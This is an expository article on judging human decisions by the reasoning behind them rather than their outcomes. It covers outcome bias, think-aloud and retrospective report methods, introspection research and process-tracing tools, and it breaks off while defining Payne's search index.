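# Measuring the quality of human decisions by the reasoning behind them

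## Why judge how a decision was made rather than how it turned out?

Most people usually judge a decision by what happened afterwards, such as whether the patient recovered, the investment lost money, or the forecast came true. Researchers in psychology, medicine, social work and intelligence analysis have developed methods for examining the person's reasoning instead, including what they noticed, which possibilities they weighed, and whether the conclusion followed from what they knew at the time.

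A social worker who answers a call about a child with bruises makes a judgement when she assesses how much danger the child is in. She makes a decision when she commits to a course of action, such as sending someone to the house or closing the file. Two social workers can agree that the risk is moderate and still disagree about whether it warrants a visit. An outcome measure records what happened after the decision, such as whether anyone hurt the child in the following year, or whether an answer was correct, such as whether the bruises did come from a fall. A process measure records how the social worker reached the decision, for instance whether she asked who else lived in the house before she settled on an explanation.

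Although people ultimately care about results, there are three reasons to judge a decision by how it was made. Luck affects outcomes, outcomes can take a long time to appear, and nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to.

### Luck, delay and the missing counterfactual

Suppose that one doctor makes the right call 80% of the time and another 85%, and that a hospital can check every call. How many must it check to tell the two apart? Statisticians usually set two conditions. The significance level, here 5%, caps how often luck alone would produce an apparent difference between two equally good doctors. Power, here 80%, is the chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The number of decisions needed from each doctor is then:

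n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)²

n = 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 900

1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for 5% significance (counting differences in either direction) and 80% power. The middle bracket adds the chance variation in a single right-or-wrong result for each doctor, and the last term is the square of the gap between their success rates. A doctor who makes two such decisions a week would take more than eight years to make 900. With only 100 decisions each, the weaker doctor would finish level or ahead in about one comparison in five. Larger gaps take far fewer decisions to detect, with about 200 each enough to separate 80% from 90%. The calculation assumes that both doctors see equally hard cases, but in practice the better one may well get the harder patients.

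*Detecting differences in quality of care* (Mant and Hicks, 1995) calculates how long it would take to detect a difference in quality between two imaginary hospitals, each treating 450 heart attacks a year. One uses none of the treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and 30% of its patients die. If 29% die at the other, it would take 73 years of data on deaths to establish the difference, but only four months of records to detect the difference in treatment that would cause it. The comparison somewhat favors process measures, because it counts only treatments with a proven effect on survival and, as Mant and Hicks acknowledge, leaves out things like the skill of the cardiac arrest team. But the gap between 73 years and four months is so large that process measures would probably still detect the difference sooner without that advantage.

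Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, point out that adjusting outcomes for how sick the patients were cannot account for differences that nobody recorded. It can even add bias when a factor such as age matters more in one hospital's population than in another's. They also give examples of mistakes whose harm may not appear for a long time, such as failing to check a diabetic patient's urine for protein, or omitting an antibody injection when a rhesus-negative woman gives birth to a rhesus-positive baby. A reviewer who waits for the harm to appear learns about the mistake too late to do much with the information.

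Waiting does not reveal the counterfactual, the result that the other option would have brought. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain what statisticians call selective labels, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. The only visible errors are then releases of defendants who miss court, so a judge who detained everybody would have no missed court dates on record and would look faultless by that measure. Similarly, doctors often learn for certain who had a disease only among the patients they chose to test. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses it in the prediction of acute heart disease.

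In child protection, the decision also changes the outcome. If a hotline worker sends an investigator and the child stays safe, perhaps there was never any danger, or perhaps the visit removed it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) makes this point about tools that agencies train on past cases. A few weeks in care may also give a family time to become safe, so a child's quick return home does not show that the removal was a mistake, although *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (2023) describes some short stays that way. Even a field experiment does not fully solve this problem. *Better Together?* (2025) tried to estimate how children would have fared had an algorithm alone decided which reports to investigate. For children whom human screeners had investigated and the algorithm would not have, it had to assume that leaving the family alone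 would have done no extra harm, so its estimate was only a best case for the algorithm.

If a doctor wrongly believes that a patient in intensive care will never recover and withdraws life support, the patient dies, and a measure based on outcomes counts the doctor as right. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients whose hearts had stopped. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody can know whether they would have woken, mostly because treatment was limited or some other terminal event occurred before any recovery could be seen. Shen and colleagues warn that a computer model fitted to such records would largely reproduce doctors' past decisions about when to give up. They instead used estimates of each patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued, which Elmer, Coppler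 and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, had gathered from three to five clinical experts per patient. Shen and colleagues treat these informed guesses as evidence of what experts believe rather than as a record of what would have happened.

### Outcome bias

People who accept all of this in principle still let results affect how they judge a decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate "the quality of thinking" behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation.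 His physician decides to operate. The students saw this case twice, far apart in the sequence, once ending in success and once in death.

The students gave the physician 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven matched pairs of cases, a good result added 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons and the failed one higher in 9.3%. In the rest they gave equal ratings, often because they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understates the effect. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias in their ratings.

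It is sometimes reasonable to hold a bad result against someone. If an assessor doesn't know what the decider knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect that the decider ignored a warning, and everyone can learn about the true odds from a run of similar results. Baron and Hershey therefore define outcome bias as the effect of the outcome on an assessor who already has all the relevant information that the decider had. A further experiment with 40 people makes it harder to argue that the outcome influenced the students only because they imagined the physician knew something they didn't. It used money gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know, and on a scale from −30 to 30 a win raised the rating of the choice by about 10 points. People also thought better of someone who had turned down a gamble when they heard that the gamble would have lost.

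Twenty students are not many, but the result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering more than 2,000 people, has 1.66 against 0.88, and there the version with the death put the risk of the operation at 2% instead of 8%, so the decision that people marked down was the safer one. (A neighbouring claim has done less well. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm that chance results sway ratings of how ethical a decision was.)

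In the study by Aiyer and colleagues, only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, a much smaller share than the seven in eight at Pennsylvania. Those 44 still showed the bias. A decision theorist would say the others lapsed, but their judgments may be closer to a considered opinion, or they may have understood the question differently.

Professional assessors also judge decisions by how they turned out. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam to give each of six written cases a mark out of 10. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last paragraph, where the patient either recovered or came to harm. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25, below the Dutch pass mark of 6, when the patient came to harm. Yet about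 97% of the points in the supervisors' written feedback concerned the diagnostic process, so they appear to have believed that they were marking the reasoning. Asking assessors to concentrate on process is evidently not enough if they know how the case ended. Hindsight causes similar trouble when experts review old case files.

### What counts as a good process

Standard advice to managers is now to judge decisions by process rather than outcome. The US National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for heads of transport agencies, uses the poker term "resulting" for judging a play by whether it won the hand. The guide lists four marks of a good decision: it fits the facts; it fits the values of the person or organisation making it; it is practical, which includes being acceptable to politicians and the public; and it leaves room to change course. These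 are sensible, but not all of them measure reasoning. A carefully reasoned proposal can fail the third because a minister's mood suddenly changes. The first requires the decision-maker's assessment to reflect how the world works, and an assessor who checks that against later events is again judging by outcome.

Research on reasoning tends to use narrower standards, and four come up repeatedly.

A consistency test checks whether a person's choices contradict each other. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) uses the best-known version, in which a person assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a value to each result, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. The test's main attraction is that it can be applied without knowing the right answer or how the decision turned out. But it also allows many unreasonable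 beliefs. A social worker who is convinced that all single fathers are dangerous, and always acts on that belief, is perfectly consistent.

One standard is use of relevant evidence, which means the person looked for the facts that bore on the case and gave them sensible weight. The social worker would fail this standard. Another is consideration of alternatives, which means the person considered more than one explanation or course of action. In one of the Rotterdam cases, the trainee treats breathlessness as pneumonia without thinking of a clot in the lung, and by this standard the reasoning is equally poor whether or not the antibiotics work. The last standard is compliance with law or professional rules, such as the duty to tell a patient about the options before asking for consent. It is the easiest to check from a file, but a person can meet it with very little thought.

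Choosing a measure of decision quality is partly a matter of values. In *Decision Quality Is a Preference-Sensitive Formative Concept*, Dowie and Kaltoft (2020) argue that decision quality, unlike appendicitis, isn't something a patient either has or doesn't have. They say it consists of whatever components people agree to include, so no measure can be the gold standard. They compare two instruments for patients' decisions. The Decision Quality Instrument for breast cancer surgery has 15 factual questions and eight about goals and concerns. A decision counts as good if the patient passes the knowledge test and received a treatment that matches her goals. MyDecisionQuality, which Kaltoft and Dowie helped to develop, has the patient rate the decision on eight criteria and say how much each one matters to her. She does this as soon as possible after deciding, so that neither the result nor regret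 can affect the score. A woman who felt well supported but remembered few of the facts could do well on MyDecisionQuality and fail the Decision Quality Instrument.

The standard for good reasoning may be chosen by a researcher, as with Helzner, or by the person making the decision. Lilford and colleagues suggest that professional societies, or groups of providers and patients, should help to set clinical standards. Legislators and courts set others. These different origins do not make the standards arbitrary, but a score for "good reasoning" means little unless readers know who set the standard and what it required.

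### Reasoning and "process of care"

In medicine, "process" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the one used here. A process-of-care measure checks whether staff took a recommended step, such as operating on a broken hip within 24 hours, or monitoring breathing rates on a ward and responding when they worsened. Counting treatments, as Mant and Hicks did, is also a measure of this kind. These measures don't assess the reasoning behind a decision. A doctor can give aspirin by rote, or withhold it for an excellent reason that the checklist doesn't include.

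Process-of-care measures have a big advantage over measures of reasoning because randomised trials can show that a step in care saves lives before anyone starts counting how often it is done. Mant and Hicks say that monitoring process is inappropriate without such evidence. Measures of reasoning seldom have trials behind them, and whether better reasoning leads to better decisions is an empirical question. Outcomes are also still useful. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) calls them the measures of greater intrinsic interest. Lilford and colleagues oppose using outcomes to punish or reward, but would keep them for research and as a warning when a hospital's results suddenly shift.

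### How researchers get at reasoning

Reasoning can't be observed directly, so every method relies on some trace of it. In a think-aloud protocol, a person voices their thoughts while doing a task, and a researcher records and transcribes them. In a retrospective report, the person describes their thinking after the task, with or without a prompt such as a video or the case file. Process tracing is the broader term for recording observations over time before a choice, such as speech, eye movements or the order in which someone opens pieces of information. Judgement analysis fits a statistical model to many judgements by one person to infer how much weight they gave each cue, such as a patient's age or a test result. In a reasoning audit, experts grade the reasoning recorded in a report, note or case file against stated criteria, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria with a scoring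 scale). Many studies use vignettes, short written cases like those in Rotterdam, so that everyone faces the same problem.

Four terms describe how far to trust the results.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. If graders reliably give long case notes higher marks for reasoning, whatever the notes contain, the score partly measures length.

Reactivity occurs when measuring someone's thinking changes the thinking or its result. If a researcher asks a nurse to explain each step, she may check a chart she would otherwise have skipped, and the recording then shows better care than she usually gives.

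Veridicality is how closely a report matches the thinking that took place. A magistrate might sincerely say that she weighed a defendant's job and family ties, even though her decisions over 200 cases followed only the seriousness of the charge.

Inter-rater reliability is how closely independent raters agree on the same material. Researchers often measure it with an intraclass correlation (ICC) for scores and a statistic called kappa for categories. In both, 1 is perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two doctors in the Rotterdam study separately sorted the supervisors' comments. Their agreement was moderate to fairly good, with a kappa of 0.74 on whether a comment used polite phrasing, 0.62 on whether it was about process and 0.52 on whether it was about the outcome. High agreement does not guarantee validity. Two supervisors who both knew that the patient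 had come to harm might have agreed on a 5 when they might have agreed on a 6 had the patient gone home.

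## What does thinking aloud reveal, and can it be trusted?

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed strong chess players positions from games they did not know and had them think aloud while they chose a move. He could not have done this at a tournament, where the opponent would have heard the plan. Similarly, a doctor can hardly name every disease that crosses her mind while the patient is listening. Researchers therefore usually take the task out of its social setting and present it as a chess position or a written case. Ericsson and Simon, whose theory underlies most think-aloud research, point out in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998) that the moves players choose under these conditions closely track their skill in tournaments. At least in chess, then, the artificial task seems to capture the real ability.

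### Running a think-aloud study

In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) told people to say everything they were thinking from the moment they saw a question until they answered it. They asked people to talk constantly, without planning or explaining what they said, and to "act as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself".

Most people, especially students, expect to explain themselves when a researcher is listening, so they first practise thinking aloud on an easy task. Ericsson and Simon suggest multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Typical speech is "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty". Anyone who knows the problem can tell that the participant has multiplied 24 by 6 to get 144 and 24 by 30 to get 720, and still has to add the two. Such fragments would be hard to follow in conversation, which is a good sign that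 the participant isn't addressing the researcher. If she says instead that she always starts with the units because her father taught her to, she is explaining herself, and the researcher should repeat the instructions before the real task begins.

The researcher says as little as possible during the task. When someone goes quiet for a few seconds, a neutral reminder such as "keep talking" is enough. A question like "Did you think of a clot?" suggests a clot to them, and a yes would be weak evidence because people can say yes without remembering anything. Even neutral prompts interrupt people. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, needed one only about once in 50 problems, and they recommend training people properly beforehand over prompting them later.

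The researcher records the session, transcribes it (increasingly with software) and divides the transcript into segments, each holding roughly one thought. A coder then sorts the segments using a coding scheme, which is a list of categories with a rule for each. To design the scheme, the researcher works out what information and which steps could lead to an answer. A second coder sorts some or all of the segments without seeing the first coder's choices.

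Suppose that a social worker thinks aloud while reading an invented report from a school. Her transcript might come out like this:

| Segment | Words | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | six-year-old, bruises on his upper arms | Fact from the file |
| 2 | both arms | Fact from the file |
| 3 | kids who fall, it's usually shins | Background knowledge |
| 4 | so maybe somebody grabbed him | Explanation |
| 5 | mum says he came off his bike | Fact from the file |
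| 6 | could be, I suppose | Explanation |
| 7 | who else is in the house | Missing information |
| 8 | doesn't say | Missing information |
| 9 | and there was a call last year | Fact from the file |
| 10 | yeah, I'd send someone | Decision |

She considered two explanations. She wondered who lived in the house before she decided, but only after it had occurred to her that someone might have grabbed the boy. Whether she asked before settling on an explanation depends on how the coding rule defines "settling", so the researcher should write the rule before reading any transcripts. The transcript also doesn't show what made up her mind. She mentioned last year's call just before stating her decision, but she may have decided at the words "both arms" and kept reading out of diligence.

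Now suppose that the second coder calls segment 3 an explanation, because it is an argument against a fall, and segment 8 a fact from the file. The coders agree on eight segments out of ten. If each had handed out the same mix of codes at random, they would have agreed on 29%, so kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is:

κ = (0.80 − 0.29) ÷ (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.72

In real studies, how well coders agree depends heavily on what they are looking for. When a second judge checked a tenth of the transcripts in the study by Russo and colleagues, reliability ranged from 0.76 for choices between gambles to 0.93 for mental addition, where the steps are obvious. In the study by Byrd and colleagues, raters judged whether people reconsidered their first answer (average kappa 0.59) and whether they voiced a reason for or against any answer (0.43). These questions are closer to what an assessor of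 professional reasoning would want to know, but the raters found them much harder to agree on.

### Why talking need not change thinking

If talking changed how people think, even a perfect transcript wouldn't show how they would have thought in silence. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, tried to work out when talking should have this effect. They start from short-term memory (also called working memory), which holds whatever a person is attending to at the moment, perhaps four items at once. People can voice what is in short-term memory, but they can voice things that have passed into long-term memory only if they manage to retrieve them.

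Someone multiplying 17 by 45 has the 45, the 7, a carried 3 and the intermediate product 315 in mind at different points, and can say each aloud. An adult adding 3 and 4 can report only the 7, because they simply remember the answer.

The theory predicts that different kinds of talking affect thinking differently. A thought that is already in words takes almost no effort to say. An image, or a plan for moving the pieces of a puzzle, has to be put into words first, so the person may slow down and leave some things unsaid, but should still go through the same steps. Giving reasons, or reporting only one kind of thing, such as every hazard a driver notices, requires the person to produce thoughts that would not otherwise have occurred, and these can affect what they do next.

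Early experiments mostly fit this account. In an experiment by Karpf (1973), described by Ericsson and Simon, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. By contrast, Gagné and Smith (1962) found that people who had to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, later solved a harder version faster and in fewer moves than people who had not given reasons. Wilder and Harvey (1971) found that stating the reasons silently reduced the number of moves just as much, so the benefit came from having to find a reason, not from saying it aloud.

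Better performance is a problem for anyone trying to measure how people normally think, even if it is welcome in a classroom. An unpublished study by Baranowski, also in the review by Ericsson and Simon, found the same problem with professionals. Psychologists judged two series of clinical profiles. In the second series, some had to talk through their judgements while the experimenter asked for more explanation where it seemed useful. These psychologists took two or three times as long as they had in silence. A statistical model of their judgements in one series also fit their judgements in the other less well than it did for colleagues who worked silently both times, which suggests that they had begun to weigh the evidence differently.

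### Asking afterwards

A fire commander can't narrate his thoughts while directing a crew, so researchers often wait until the work is over and ask for a retrospective report. Ericsson and Simon advise asking straight away what the person remembers thinking on that particular occasion. "How do you usually decide these?" is a much worse question, because people may answer it by generalising from a few cases they recall or by describing how they believe one ought to decide.

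Stimulated recall adds a cue. For instance, the researcher plays back a video of a consultation, and the doctor says what she was thinking at each point. The cue may well revive memories, but it also lets her work out a plausible account on the spot.

The critical decision method is a longer interview about one difficult incident. It grew out of the psychologist John Flanagan's critical incident technique. In 1954 Flanagan described asking pilots back from combat to think of a time when they had felt acutely disoriented, and to say what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) sets out a version in which the person first tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then builds a timeline, marks the points where a decision was possible, and asks about the cues, goals and options at each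 one. Many interviewers finish with hypothetical questions, such as what a novice would have done.

Ericsson and Simon would recommend the method's focus on a single real event. Answers to the hypothetical questions fail their test completely, because they aren't memories of what the expert thought at the time. This is a bigger problem for judging how well the expert reasoned on the day than for collecting the expert's knowledge for training, which was the method's original purpose.

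Russo and colleagues tested how much people forget or invent when they report their thoughts right after solving a problem. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem: mental addition, anagrams, choices between gambles, and Raven's Matrices (a test of finding the missing figure in a pattern). Sometimes the students thought aloud as they worked. At other times they solved a problem silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards, with one of several cues in front of them.

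People who recalled their reasoning afterwards, with only their own answer as a cue, forgot much of it. On Raven's Matrices they made an average of 4.6 statements per problem, compared with 17.7 when thinking aloud. On addition problems the number fell less, from 10.1 to 7.6, but they left out 82% of the early steps and 30% of the late ones. A reviewer who reads a retrospective report may therefore get a reasonable idea of how someone finished but learn very little about how they started.

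Students who saw the problem again after an addition made 13.3 statements, more than the 10.1 they had made while adding. (The paper's text treats this as a decrease, but its table shows an increase.) Students could have redone the sum and listed those steps instead of recalling the original ones, so some of the extra statements were probably invented. They may also have left out real steps while they were busy adding. Without a perfect record of their thinking, nobody can tell how much of the increase was invented.

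The closest thing to stimulated recall in the experiment was a replay of the student's own eye movements over the problem. Students made 15.6 statements per anagram with the replay, compared with 13.2 when thinking aloud. However, the instructions also asked students to explain why they had looked where they did. Russo and colleagues themselves call this improper and advise treating the results with scepticism.

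### Do people know why they decided?

All these methods assume that people have something accurate to report. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that they often don't. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

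In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie them together. After several minutes, he would wander past and set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord as a hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, and all of them credited that instead.

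Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people don't remember the cause of a judgment, they explain it by drawing on shared beliefs about what usually causes what. They cite an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows to support this. Women read a long file on a job applicant. The versions differed in whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a car accident, and in whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each factor had influenced them. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how such factors would affect someone's ratings.

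The readers' accounts of what influenced their judgments of the applicant's intelligence matched the real effects of the factors almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. The guessers did just as well, at 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, the correlation was −0.31, and the guessers were about equally wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it beats an outsider's guess. That is a good test, but this experiment applied it rather crudely. Each correlation compares group averages over just five factors, and those averages could hide a reader who knew exactly what had influenced her.

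They also admit choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. In their defence, they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.

This argument poses a problem for anyone assessing professionals. Earlier research had found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could report with some accuracy how much weight they gave to different pieces of information. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these professionals were reciting their training. A doctor who says she weighed a patient's age and blood pressure, as she would have learned to do from any textbook, may be right without having observed her own thinking.

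Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies had asked the wrong questions. A woman who read about the spilled coffee never compared herself with a reader whose file left it out, so she had no memory of what difference the coffee made and could only theorise. They also objected that too much time had passed before the questions, which is less convincing, because Nisbett and Wilson say they usually asked within seconds, or minutes at most. In Maier's cord experiment, the only people who failed to mention the hint were those who said the solution had come in a single step.

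The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they reach, and Ericsson and Simon point out that this is what a think-aloud protocol collects. But people cannot reliably report what caused their judgement. The shoppers could have said truthfully that they were looking at the fourth pair and liked the feel of it, but not that they liked it because it was on the right.

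When people report only what they are doing, their words can match their behaviour very closely. In card-sorting experiments by Dulany and O'Connell (1963), participants stated a rule before placing each card and then followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Professional decisions can seldom be checked this clearly, because few of them follow one short rule.

Reasons that people give afterwards deserve much less trust. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. The researchers found very few differences in wording between these reasons and reasons for real choices, so a reviewer who had only the written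 explanations would have had little chance of telling them apart.

### Does thinking aloud change the result?

Asking people for their thoughts instead of their reasons avoids much of that trouble, but it still leaves reactivity, the possibility that talking changes the thinking. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, each student did four tasks, each under a different condition, so we can compare the accuracy of students who thought aloud with that of students who stayed silent and didn't have to give a report. The times below are for problems the students got right.

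| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two gambles | up 20 percentage points | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Adding three three-digit numbers | down 14 percentage points | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Anagrams | no significant change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Raven's Matrices | no significant change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

Ericsson and Simon's theory can explain some of these results. Mental addition fills short-term memory with partial sums, and they had warned that talking could disrupt such tasks. But talking should not have disrupted the gambles, since the students were working with numbers they could easily say. Raven's Matrices seemed at risk because the patterns need translating into words, yet it was the only task on which neither accuracy nor speed changed significantly.

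Russo and colleagues suggest that the gamblers did better because someone was listening. Each choice required tedious multiplication, and people working in private tend to take shortcuts. Hearing their own partial results may have helped too. Both explanations were proposed after the results were known, and each accuracy figure rests on only six students, so a few who were unusually good or bad at arithmetic could have shifted it. Accuracy also changed in some of the conditions where students reported afterwards, perhaps because they knew they would have to explain themselves.

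A much larger body of evidence looks reassuring. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best combined about 95 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Asking people to describe or explain their thinking did improve performance, as the theory predicts. Every kind of reporting tended to slow people down.

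But an average near zero can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Russo and colleagues also found no significant effect when they averaged over their four tasks, despite a rise of 20 points in one and a fall of 14 in another. An unchanged result also doesn't prove that people thought the same way. Russo and colleagues cite an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti (1989) in which shoppers who thought aloud chose the same products as silent ones, but compared them more by feature and less by brand. That is a serious problem for a measure of how people decide, and checking only what they chose would miss it.

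The effect can also depend on the person. Fox and Charness, in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes* (2010), found that older adults who thought aloud scored higher on Raven's Matrices than those who worked silently, by 0.73 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.92 in another. The study's other tasks showed no such gain. Naming the features of a pattern may draw attention to details that a silent solver overlooks. A researcher who used thinking aloud to compare older and younger people's reasoning on this test would overestimate the older group's relative ability.

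Two more recent experiments that tried to follow Ericsson and Simon's rules had different results. In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, Ali and Peebles (2013) gave 60 psychology students six line graphs, one of which showed how maize yield depended on plant density and nitrogen. Students who studied each graph silently and then said what it meant interpreted more of them correctly than students who thought aloud throughout. When all 60 students were ranked from worst to best, the average rank was 40.8 in the silent group and 24.6 in the think-aloud group.

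Ali and Peebles also tested two other explanations. The experimenter's presence might have impaired people's performance, so one group thought aloud alone in the room. The silent students might also have benefited from having to sum up their understanding for someone else, so another group thought aloud and then gave a summary. Both groups still did poorly, with average ranks of 27.0 and 29.6.

Byrd and colleagues used riddles designed to tempt people into a wrong answer. One asks what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. The answer is second, but many people think it is first. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on the number of right answers or tempting wrong ones. Only the first of the paper's two studies, with 99 of the 201 participants, included a silent group for comparison. With about 50 people in each group, that study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference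 of about 0.56 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. After every riddle, both groups also had to say whether the tempting answer had occurred to them, which may have made the silent group more careful than usual.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. A riddle is short, already in words and still on the screen when people answer it. To read one of the graphs, a student has to turn a picture into words while keeping three variables in mind. One student reported having to ignore maize yield for the graph to make sense. Talking uses some of the same limited mental capacity, which is also the most likely reason it hurt mental addition.

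The instructions differed as well. Byrd's participants were told not to explain anything, and they typed their answers separately. The students reading graphs had to say as many relationships as they could find, and if they got stuck, the experimenter suggested interpreting the parts they understood. Ali and Peebles regard this as ordinary thinking aloud, but it comes close to asking for an explanation, and the researchers also marked what the students said aloud as their answers. Explaining usually helps people, however, so being asked to explain can't easily account for the poor results. Each group also had only 15 students, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it.

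None of this lets a researcher predict confidently whether talking will affect a new task. Russo and colleagues recommend adding a silent group and comparing accuracy and time. This is good advice, especially when people must hold several figures in mind or might work harder because someone is listening.

### What people cannot put into words

Even when thinking aloud doesn't change how people think, it leaves out some of their thinking. People asked for their mother's maiden name answer immediately, but if asked how they came up with it, they can only say that it came to them. Recognising a face or a familiar word may take a tenth of a second or less, and according to Ericsson and Simon only the result reaches short-term memory. Well-practised skills are similar, because with enough repetition the intermediate steps stop passing through attention.

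People tend to go quiet when a problem gets hard, which may be when a researcher would most like to hear them. The German psychologist Karl Duncker warned in a 1935 monograph that "a protocol is relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

Coders can easily mistake unspoken reflection for a lack of reflection. Byrd and colleagues classed about 20% of the correct riddle answers in their first study, and about 32% in their second, as unreflective because the speaker neither reconsidered an answer nor voiced a reason. Someone who says only "2nd" may have seen the answer at once, or may have rejected "1st" too quickly to mention it.

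Practice makes the problem worse for anyone assessing experts. Ericsson and Simon noted in 1980 that a novice may be able to voice steps that an expert no longer notices. By 1998 they were stressing that experts who think aloud still voice a good deal of planning, evaluation and reasoning about alternatives. The same consultant might recognise a rash on sight without being able to explain how, then spend five minutes reasoning aloud about whether the patient's kidneys can tolerate the drug. If the scoring scheme gives a point for each diagnosis mentioned, a trainee who talks through six will score higher than she does.

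## What can be inferred from behaviour without asking the person?

A consultant who recognises a rash on sight may be unable to explain how, but her behaviour still provides evidence. A camera can record where she looked and for how long, and a researcher can collect a hundred of her diagnoses and work out which features of the patients changed her answer. Neither method relies on her understanding her own thinking or being willing to disclose it, so both offer a check on what people say when they think aloud. However, it is difficult to infer how she reasoned from what she did.

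### Recording what people look up

In the 1970s the psychologist John Payne pioneered a way of watching people gather facts before a choice. On an information board, each row is an option, such as a flat, and each column is an attribute, such as the rent or the distance to work. An envelope in each position holds a card with the fact on it, and the researcher records which envelopes the person opens and in what order. *The role of process data in the development and testing* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011) describes a computer version called Mouselab and related tools. In Mouselab, the person uses a mouse to open boxes that hide the facts, and the program also records how long each box stays open.

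An eye tracker doesn't need the boxes. It shines infrared light on the eye, and a camera follows the reflection from the cornea relative to the centre of the pupil, which shows where on the screen the person is looking. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* that the eye moves in jumps, called saccades, between pauses of roughly a tenth of a second or more, called fixations. The tracker records the place, length and order of the fixations. It produces several hundred data points a second, so researchers usually mark a few regions of the screen in advance and add up the time spent looking at each.

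All these tools show people a menu of facts, which hints at what they should consider. A social worker who opens a box labelled "other adults in the home" gives weaker evidence of good reasoning than one who thinks to ask about them. Active information search removes the hint by giving people only a bare description of the problem, so they have to ask for everything else. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and his co-authors report that people in these studies often ask what they could do to keep things under control instead of how likely the various results are, although probabilities are central to most theories of risky choice.

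### The search index

Payne also proposed a way to summarise the order of a search in one number. Imagine that a social worker has time for one home visit today and three families to choose between. Her screen has nine closed boxes for each family. If she opens two boxes in a row about the same family, she has moved within an option. If she opens the same box for two families in a row, such as the age of the child, she has moved within an attribute. Moves that change both don't count. The index is then:

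search index = (moves within an option − moves within an attribute) ÷ (moves within an option + moves within an attribute)

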